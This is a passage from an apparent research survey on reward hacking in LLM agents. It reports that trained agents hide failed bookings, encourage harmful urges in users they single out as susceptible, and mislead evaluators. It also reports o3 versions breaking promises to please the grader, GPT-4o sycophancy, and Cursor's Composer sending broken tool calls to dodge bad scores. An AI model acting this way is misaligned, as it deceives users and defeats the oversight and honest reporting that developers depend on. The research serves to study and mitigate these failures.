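In a separate run with the smaller Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. A model of this size solves almost no AIME problems before training, and the 2024 set has only 30 problems, so 3.3% is a single problem. The run therefore shows a large rise in reward with no real gain in accuracy, rather than a loss. It is also a harsh test, because even a perfect scorer has little to reinforce when the model almost never finds a correct solution. Gao and colleagues, whose model lost more than half its accuracy, provide better evidence that a PRM can damage a working model.

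The Skywork policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. Tiwari and colleagues had the policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems rephrased, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the higher reward came from wording.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model, rephrased | 0.472 |
| From the trained model, as written | 0.641 |

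Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The researchers attribute this share to style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy barely changed on the training problems, so it isn't evidence of better mathematics and may just as well come from kinds of content that the scorer overrates.

In the edit tests, rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork scorer's rating by only 0.02 on average. The two results involve scorers of different sizes, so the comparison is rough. But a scorer's ratings can seem unaffected by style on ordinary solutions because few of them contain the wording it overrates, and training makes that wording common. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend testing a PRM by training a policy against it before relying on it.

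### Counselling with a score for every reply

The closest test of a learned approval reward applied at each turn is in counselling. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's replies. The reward came from a preference model, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Its training data came from clinical psychologists' annotations, so it predicts what an expert reading the conversation would approve of, not what the patient would.

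In the main experiment, the policy wrote the next reply in a recorded conversation and the preference model scored that reply. The researchers tested the policy separately on MindEval, in which it talks to a simulated patient for ten turns and a judging model rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. The preference score rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training.

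The trained policy picked up many small habits, such as asking several questions at once, offering patients lists of options, explaining the science behind simple exercises and telling patients what they had just realised. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. One patient mentioned meeting their wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream together. The policy praised how the patient had framed this, asked what she had been like on "that first date" and offered to talk about something else. Its reply had the warmth and questions of a good one, but it had misunderstood the patient.

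Most of these habits are harmless in a single reply but become a problem when the policy uses them regardless of what the patient needs. A similar habit developed in a second task, creative writing, where almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Habits also appeared in the model's private reasoning, even though the preference model scored only the stories. The share of this reasoning that named the online forum where the writing prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

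Baldo and colleagues then trained the policy in conversations with a simulated patient. The policy wrote up to four replies, the preference model scored each one in context, and the reward was the average score. A scorer given the earlier replies might detect that they all start with "Okay", and averaging prevents the policy from raising its reward just by adding turns. MindEval ratings still rose and then declined as the preference score increased, and several of the same habits reappeared.

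Their remedy, called Dynalize, keeps the preference model but deducts points for bad habits during training:

$$\text{reward} = p - 0.5\,n.$$

Here $p$ is the reply's preference score, and $n$ is the number of habits on the current penalty list that the reply shows.

To find the habits, a separate language model reads 32 recent replies and their scores every five training steps. Each reply is marked to show whether training is making it more or less likely. The model looks for flaws in the replies that training is reinforcing and describes each flaw so that a judge can check for it in a single reply. Each round adds at most one new penalty, which needs evidence from at least two conversations and must not duplicate an existing one. A smaller judging model then checks every training reply for all the penalized habits. The program removes the penalty for a habit when no reply in a batch shows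 it any longer.

| | Best score during training | Average over the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, preference score only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, preference score only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

By the end of training on the preference score alone, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits the method had identified, and replies averaged more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. The same language model proposed the penalties and judged MindEval, which could have biased the result, but two other judges also rated the penalised version higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points at the end of training.

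Half of the improvement in the MindEval rating comes from one criterion, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid set formulas. The penalties target nearly the same quality. The other four criteria rose less, including clinical accuracy, which went from 3.54 to 3.73. The patients were also simulated, so the rating doesn't show whether real patients would benefit.

Penalties of this kind can only respond to habits that are visible in several replies. The method would soon catch a booking agent that opened every message with "Okay". It would have more trouble catching an agent's false claim to have paid for a ticket, because the language model that looks for flaws reads the messages, not the payment records.

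### Retraining the scorer

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the preference model using the list of habits. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a reply with none of the habits beat a reply with at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons, retrained the preference model and trained a new policy on it. The new policy's MindEval ratings again rose and then fell. The preference model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.5% before retraining and 78.6% after, so held-out accuracy would not have revealed whether the repair had worked.

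The researchers describe the new policy's habits as mostly different from the old ones, but several look very similar, including asking several questions at once and restating the patient's words before a question. The new policy also had an opposite habit, sometimes ending conversations with a single word or fragment, such as "Night." Many of the listed habits made replies longer, so the new comparisons may have taught the preference model to overrate brevity.

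Retraining worked better in ALFWorld, probably because the new labels were based on game outcomes. Choudhury labelled each new action by whether the attempts containing it succeeded. In the counselling comparisons, the preferred replies had to score in the top quarter according to the old preference model, so any mistake that was not on the list of habits could pass into the new training data as an example of a good reply.

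Repeated retraining with reliable labels has limits too. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examines several rounds of retraining in a simulated chat setting. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains in performance. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safe but limited how much it could improve. Policies that started from other points often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. It is therefore better to retrain the reward model before the policy has over-optimised heavily. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one method for doing so, PRIME, which updates the PRM at every training iteration using only whether the final answers were right.

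### Limiting drift and adding more scorers

Developers can also keep the policy close to behaviour that the scorer has already seen. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the policy's probabilities differ from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is normally the model before reinforcement learning. Choudhury instead used the policy from the previous round, since the PRM had learned from that policy's rollouts.

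The penalty applies to any change, so it slows real improvement along with reward hacking. It also doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the scorer. Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye" at the wrong moment despite a penalty for drifting. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose measuring drift inside the reward model instead. They trained a reward model to discard information unrelated to people's preferences, and found that hacked chat replies were outliers in its internal representation, while normal replies from the trained policy were not. Developers could use the share of outliers as the warning that Choudhury's ensemble failed to provide, but this measure has not been through the same test on an agent's individual steps.

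Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these repairs in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They used reward models that score whole responses, so the results are only indirect evidence about step scores. One task measured sycophancy, defined as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measured how often the model cheated on programming tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

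| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Cheating on code | Code solved properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No repair | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Penalty for drift | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retraining on examples that split an ensemble | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
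| Retraining on a hacking model's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The drift penalty removed about 40% of the added sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by 9 points, while the ensemble removed just over half and lowered helpfulness by 12 points. According to Beigi and colleagues, methods that rely on disagreement between reward models are weak because models trained on the same data share its biases and so agree on the same wrong answer. The two 7-billion-parameter scorers in *Reward Under Attack* fail in different ways. Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining such scorers but did not test a combination.

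The auditor in the last row is the researchers' own method. They first train a "hacker" model to get high rewards from the reward model while avoiding detection, alongside a classifier, the auditor, that learns to recognise the hacker's responses from the reward model's internal activity. The auditor then reduces the reward for any suspicious response while the real policy trains. This brought sycophancy almost back to its starting level with little loss of helpfulness, but the policy still cheated on code nearly five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

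### Training the scorer against attacks

Adversarial training makes a scorer learn from examples designed to mislead it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies it to mathematics. A generator model rewrites a correct solution step as an incorrect one, and a process reward model (PRM) then judges the step. The generator gets 1 if the step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to produce subtler errors. In one problem about dice, the generator began by miscounting odd faces and ended by taking a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

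The researchers then trained a 12-billion-parameter model with different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 76.8% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% |
| The best other PRM | 83.0% |
| The adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% |

This is good evidence that a better PRM gives a more useful reward. Final accuracy does not show how well the PRM would hold up under a longer search for its mistakes, and it still made some. It accepted solutions that applied theorems without checking their conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a series that did not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the PRM never learned to catch errors of this kind because their generator was too weak to produce them.

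*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) looked more directly at which exploits remain after a scorer is repaired. Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to school problems, changed the answer to a wrong one and searched for additions that would raise the Qwen scorer's average step score. Adding steps that appeared to verify the answer worked well because those steps scored higher than the rest of the solution. Fine-tuning the scorer on successful attacks cut the share of new problems with such an exploit from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. But the most effective remaining attack still raised the score by about 0.2, compared with a maximum of 0.33 before fine-tuning. A policy would need to find only one such attack for reinforcement learning to make it common.

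For the same reason, a developer can't judge safety from the proportion of attacks fixed. Shihab and Afrin proved that this proportion alone puts no limit on the severity of the worst remaining attack. In a simulation with 576 types of attack, repairing 96% of them left one at 62% of the original maximum severity. In the tests on the real scorer, the successful attacks used for the repair were all false verification steps, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds. These tests also used a fixed set of editing methods, while a policy in training would have far more freedom. For example, Rahman and colleagues' model solved an unrelated problem to get a good verdict.

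Both kinds of adversarial training also need a way to identify mistakes without relying on the scorer. Juneja and colleagues used a program that compared each altered step with a reference solution, and Shihab and Afrin checked the final answer. A travel company could check an agent's statements about fares and payments against its own records. Such checks would not help with a compliment about Lisbon, because a scorer that predicts the compliment will please the user is correct, so adversarial training has no error to fix.

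## How agents gain approval by influencing the person

Even a scorer that made no mistakes would sometimes reward an agent for harming its user. The user may be pleased because the agent has told them something false or encouraged a wish that will hurt them, and the scorer would correctly record that they are pleased. In the invented attempt D, the agent gains approval by deception when it falsely reports a booking. An agent can also gain approval by sycophancy.

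In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced both behaviours by training models on ratings from simulated users. One of their experiments is very close to attempt D.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and down

The main experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Another copy of the same model usually played the user, and GPT-4o-mini did so in one environment. After each of the agent's replies, the simulated user's model rated it from 1 to 10. Instead of taking a single number, the researchers used the average rating,

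$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p_t(k),$$

where $p_t(k)$ is the probability the model gave to rating $k$ for reply $t$. They averaged these scores over each conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations then counted as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They chose this indirect method because the simulated users were very bad at giving thumbs only rarely, as real users do.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a model on examples that are each labeled good or bad. This suits thumbs data because users rarely compare two replies to the same message. Each reply got the label of its whole conversation, and KTO made thumbs-up replies more likely and thumbs-down replies less likely. The new model then held new conversations, and the process repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

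| Environment | Situation | Turns | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | 1 | To encourage the urge |
| Booking assistance | The user wants a booking, but the agent's tool has failed | 2 | To hide the failure |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and may then do it | 2 | To leave out the risks |
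| Political questions | The user's question reveals their political views | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved well, except in some action-advice conversations. KTO has no special way to explore new behaviour and relies on random variation in the model's replies. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

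These results cover conversations of one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also trained agents on conversations of up to ten, but training was so unstable that harmful behaviour did not rise significantly above its level in the shorter ones. They blame their training method, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent trained with a better method would learn to manipulate someone gradually.

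### A booking agent that hides a failed search

Each booking conversation starts with scripted turns. The user asks for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The agent asks for details and calls a search tool, which returns an error, for example because a database is down. The model being trained then takes over. In one example, a user who wants to fly from San Francisco to Bali is worried about mischievous monkeys at the temples.

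Simulated users tended to give low ratings to replies that mentioned the error, and the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning it. It could claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of booking (for instance, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather), or carry on as if it had never searched, perhaps by asking for more information. All three could work because the user saw only the agent's messages, not its tool calls.

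The set-up made this deception easy for the agent to discover. The agent's instructions said that its primary goal was a great user experience and that users would not know about an error unless the agent mentioned it. The rating model's instructions included the line "The user doesn't like errors." But the agent's instructions also prohibited giving ticket details without a successful tool call, so training on approval taught it to break an explicit rule. The experiment is weaker evidence of how readily an agent would work out on its own what its users cannot see.

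The researchers also asked some models to write out their reasoning before replying. In the Bali conversation, the original model planned to apologise for the error. After training, the model planned a helpful reply "without mentioning the error", reasoning that this would make the user more confident about the trip. Models that reasoned first typically stopped inventing ticket information but still did not mention the error. Written reasoning may not show what actually determines a reply, but in it the models almost always justified the rewarded behaviour as good for the user, both here and in therapy talk.

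Deception of users could also spread from one task to another. A model trained only on action advice learned to lie consistently about bookings.

### Singling out susceptible users

In the first therapy-talk experiment, every simulated user rewarded encouragement of their harmful urges. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic because many real people would prefer honest advice, so they divided the users into a susceptible group and a non-susceptible group. In conversations about overspending, for example, the rating model's instructions said that susceptible users wanted the chatbot to approve of the spending, while the others wanted it to tell them to stop. The agent could read background notes on each user, which described the susceptible ones as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot.

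Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the agent learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of fading as the group shrank.

One comparison used a model trained with 10% susceptible users. A restaurant owner who had gone three days without methamphetamine asked whether a small dose would help him get through the week at work. Given notes that he treated the therapist's words as absolute truth, the agent told him to take it. The agent urged him not to, and suggested exercise or meditation, when the notes instead described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

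A simple calculation shows why rarity does not protect susceptible users. Suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by $g$ and lowers anyone else's by $l$. If the agent's information implies a probability $q$ that the user is susceptible, encouragement increases the expected rating when

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l.$$

If the agent has no clue about the user, $q$ is 0.02, and encouragement increases the agent's expected reward only if $g$ is more than 49 times $l$. If the notes raise $q$ to 0.9, $g$ only has to be more than a ninth of $l$. The reward therefore favours an agent that can tell users apart.

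Further tests, in which half the users were susceptible, showed how little information the agent needed:

| Difference between susceptible and other users | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear differences in their first message, with no background notes | The agent learned to target them faster than with the original notes |
| Subtle differences in their first message, with no background notes | It struggled with one turn but had no trouble with two |
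| Identical first messages | Over several turns, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |
| Notes suggesting a favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for others | It learned to target them faster than with the original notes |

Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful, and so slower to try harmful replies. The colour test shows that a clue can be unrelated to vulnerability, so a travel company could remove every sensitive detail from its customer profiles and still leave something that correlates with susceptibility. The tests with subtle or no differences between first messages matter more for agents that hold long conversations, because users' later replies can reveal how they will react.

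### Why sycophancy tests missed the problem

Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. In the first sycophancy test, the models answered 1,070 quiz questions with and without a hint of what the user thought the answer was, to measure how much the hint changed their accuracy. In the second, they gave feedback on 210 arguments, mathematics solutions and poems, sometimes with a note that the user liked or had written the piece. In the toxicity test, they completed 400 unfinished sentences.

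Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. The tests gave the model a quiz question or a poem from an anonymous person, without the details that triggered the harmful behaviour, such as notes describing a dependent patient. The researchers compare the harmful behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

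The problem is also easy to miss in averages. An agent that gives harmful advice to all of the 2% and to nobody else does so only 2% of the time overall. A developer would be more likely to notice by examining conversations like those used in training and comparing the agent's behaviour across different kinds of users. Someone would still have to recognise the harm. Judging models could do so in therapy talk and political questions, but they often missed the subtler steering in the other two environments.

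### The objection that simulated feedback is unrealistic

The simulated users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers' prompts led them to. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that consistently fails and harmful actions that users go on to enjoy. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. Repeatedly deploying these models and retraining them on real users would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Some real people do reward agreement, rate a reply before its consequences appear, or fail to understand what an agent has done. Given the 2% result, a small minority of such people could be enough for manipulation to emerge.

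This reply is more convincing for booking assistance than for therapy talk. Even a sensible customer can miss a failed search that happens out of sight. The therapy result depends on a group of users who reliably reward harmful encouragement and whom the agent can recognise. The experiment assumes that such a group exists and shows what training does in that case.

The constant tool failures are a more serious limitation because they left the agent with no honest way to deliver what the user wanted. Training could only reinforce admitting the failure or evading it. An agent whose tool usually works could earn good ratings by making bookings. It would still gain by hiding occasional failures, but these experiments can't show how strongly it would learn to do so.

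### Safety data and a filtering model

The researchers first tried mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safety data had worked. One likely reason for the mismatch is that general safety examples contain few situations like a failed booking or an over-dependent patient, so a model can learn good behaviour from them without unlearning the harmful behaviour.

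The second repair used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried four versions. One asked the model a general question about harm, and another gave it a long list of principles. A third used a five-point scale and removed any conversation that scored above 2. The last used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages did not always help.

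In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material. But the models learned from the borderline cases that remained, and later wrote text far more harmful than the conversations the filter had let through. If the filter allows mild encouragement and users rate it above honest advice, training still pushes the model towards encouragement.

In booking assistance, filtering could stop the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge was given the tool's error message, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through. This behaviour is harder for users to discover than a false confirmation, which they will find out about by the time they reach the airport. If the agent talks them out of going to Bali,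 they may never learn that the search failed.

### Human evaluators who accepted wrong answers

Williams and colleagues cited a study of paid evaluators as evidence that real people are vulnerable too. In that study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on a reward that imitates people's judgements. For the passages, they used one reward model trained on judgements on this task and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded code for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

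The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. They earned more for correct judgements. They judged single responses, so the study does not cover influence over several turns.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Wrong responses accepted, before training | After training |
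|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct responses barely rose. The evaluators checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

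The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its mistake was easier to find. When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

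These results are now in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer, according to a check with GPT-4o. The reward models had not seen the passages at all. The model therefore usually had too little information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, but a persuasive argument could still score well. Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

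The critics repeated the experiment that used the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. They blame the original reward hacking entirely on the missing text, but the choice of model or the added reasoning must also have mattered. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose.

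The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming result. In a reply included in the post, the original researchers argue that cutting off long inputs is common practice and that hiding the passage imitates supervisors who have no time to read it.

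The critique casts doubt on the claim that ordinary training would produce models like those in the study, but not on the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from them. However, the disputed conditions can be normal for an agent's users. Someone booking a flight through an agent usually cannot see the search results, just as the reward model could not see the passage. In both studies, the model also lacked something it needed for the task, either a working tool or the full text. The risk is therefore probably greatest on tasks where the agent often fails and the user cannot check its work.

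### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies. Increasing $\lambda$ in the combined objective for an agent has a similar effect.

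The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from training without the thumbs signal. The case shows that a product trained partly on user ratings became more sycophantic, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI described training in which responses to a prompt were rated, and did not describe a reward for influencing a user over several turns.

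OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the GPT-4o update. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly tested the model on the signal that had helped train it. Meta had a similar problem with hearts, which kept rising as its chatbot learned to say "bye" at the wrong moment. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the updated model was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it decided to release the update.

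OpenAI has since promised to include tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. Tests for broad flattery might have caught this update, but the results from therapy talk suggest that they could still miss an agent that flatters only the users who reward it.

OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Later ratings would help when users eventually discover a deception, for example when they find that a ticket is missing. But they would also reward an agent for making users easier to satisfy, a danger Uesato and colleagues described. The proposal to train only on immediate approval takes the opposite approach.

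### Whether training makes models side with the grader

An agent that finds a flattering phrase by trial and error may repeat it without knowing who scores its output. A more capable model may work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, even when it knows the user wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In that study, "grader" means the automated process that scores a model's output.

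They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the difference

$$R(\text{grader wants } f) - R(\text{users want } f)$$

is positive when the model sides with the grader. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might assume that users wanted the same thing. The researchers used documents instead of simply stating the preferences in a prompt because some models recognise such a prompt as a test and choose the users for that reason.

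During training, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preferences when these conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with invented European laws. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on single-turn Python problems and on a task with several steps and tools, but weaker or mixed on two other sets of coding tasks.

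A second experiment tested honesty and put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership instead of users. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
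|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but much less honest when it had learned the opposite. A test could therefore be very misleading about the model's honesty if the model expects the test to reward honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they cheated by editing the tests. This training made gpt-oss-120b far more willing to ignore what users wanted. On single-turn Python problems, its gap in favour of the grader over users rose from 29 to 83 percentage points, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 0 to 7.

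The changes during training are more reliable than the size of any single gap. A model deliberately trained to please users, which the researchers used to check their method, still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They think this model had not learned its goal very well. The o3 results also come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

None of these models was trained with a reward for user approval. With such a reward, the grader is the user's rating or a model that predicts it, so doing what the user wants would usually seem to earn a high reward. The user's wishes and the reward conflict when the truth would displease the user, as with the failed search for flights to Bali. A model that favors the reward over the user's wishes would then have an incentive to hide the failure, even if it inferred correctly that the user would want to be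 told.

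## How agents avoid receiving a bad score

An agent that hides a failure from its user still gets a score for its message. An agent can also avoid a low score by choosing actions that training never scores, or scores only for their form. Suppose the travel company deletes from its training data every conversation in which an airline's website returned an error, because its engineers don't want to blame the agent for someone else's fault. If a badly formed request triggers the same error, the agent can send one whenever a conversation is going badly, and its reward won't fall even though the user doesn't get a ticket.

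A missing score can hide a loss, so it is not the same as a score of zero. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies simple simulated tasks in which the agent sometimes sees a mark for "unobservable" in place of the reward. The agent's goal still includes the rewards it cannot see, so unseen losses count. A training program that drops unscored attempts leaves those losses out and therefore optimizes for a different goal.

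### Cursor's training on live users

The best-documented case from a real product is Composer, the coding agent in Cursor (renamed Grok Build in November 2026; Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trained the agent on its users' responses.

Each round begins with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs the new version through its coding tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A round takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day. The short rounds also keep the training data close to the current model's own behaviour, because older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

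Cursor does this because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. It has not published its full reward, but part of the reward depends on the edits the agent makes. In a test that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the company reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
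| Response time | −10.3% |

The company reported these figures about its own product, without margins of error or the underlying rates. The first two measures also resemble the signals that training rewards, so they are weak evidence that the code improved. For instance, a user who gives up and leaves sends no dissatisfied follow-up.

### Broken tool calls

Cursor's model Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. The model learned to send a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor calls this deliberate, but reinforcement learning could produce the habit without the model planning it. Penalizing failed attempts at hard tasks makes the model less likely to try them, which raises the probability of everything else it might do, including sending broken calls.

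A simple reward, which is not Cursor's, shows when this pays. Let a success earn 1 and a failure −1. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ then earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-1) = 2p - 1.$$

If a discarded attempt counts as 0, a broken call is better whenever $p$ is below 0.5.

| Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Gain from a broken call, if discarded | Gain from a broken call, if scored −1 |
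|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. A broken call scores −1, so the agent does better on average by attempting any task it has some chance of completing.

The cut-off can be higher than 0.5 because many algorithms compare each attempt's score with a baseline. A discarded attempt changes nothing in training, just as if it had scored the baseline. If the baseline is the average over all tasks and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on average, it benefits from making a broken call on any task where its chance of success is below 80%. A separate baseline for each task would remove this advantage, but it is hard to estimate when each user's request arrives only once.

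An agent that has learned to send broken calls on database problems also produces no evidence about whether it could now solve them, so it can keep avoiding these problems even after it has become able to solve them.

### The case for discarding failed attempts

To keep training stable, developers often discard invalid attempts. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains data-analysis agents, excludes any attempt that never submits an answer or has no successful tool call, so that the model does not imitate its own malformed output early in training. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports smaller and steadier updates after filtering out attempts with failed tool calls. Neither result rules out that agents could avoid low scores by making invalid attempts. Under *VeriGraph*'s rule, an agent facing a hard question could in principle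 do this by never submitting an answer.

There is some evidence that discarding attempts can encourage the behaviour that gets them discarded. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with a programming tool. When the researchers discarded attempts that ran past the length limit, the share of such attempts rose. They suspected that many contained repetitive text, which training no longer discouraged. They went back to giving overlong attempts a negative reward, and the model quickly adjusted after a spike in such attempts. Cursor also kept overlong attempts when training on simulated coding tasks because, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), excluding them brought no benefit in small trials.

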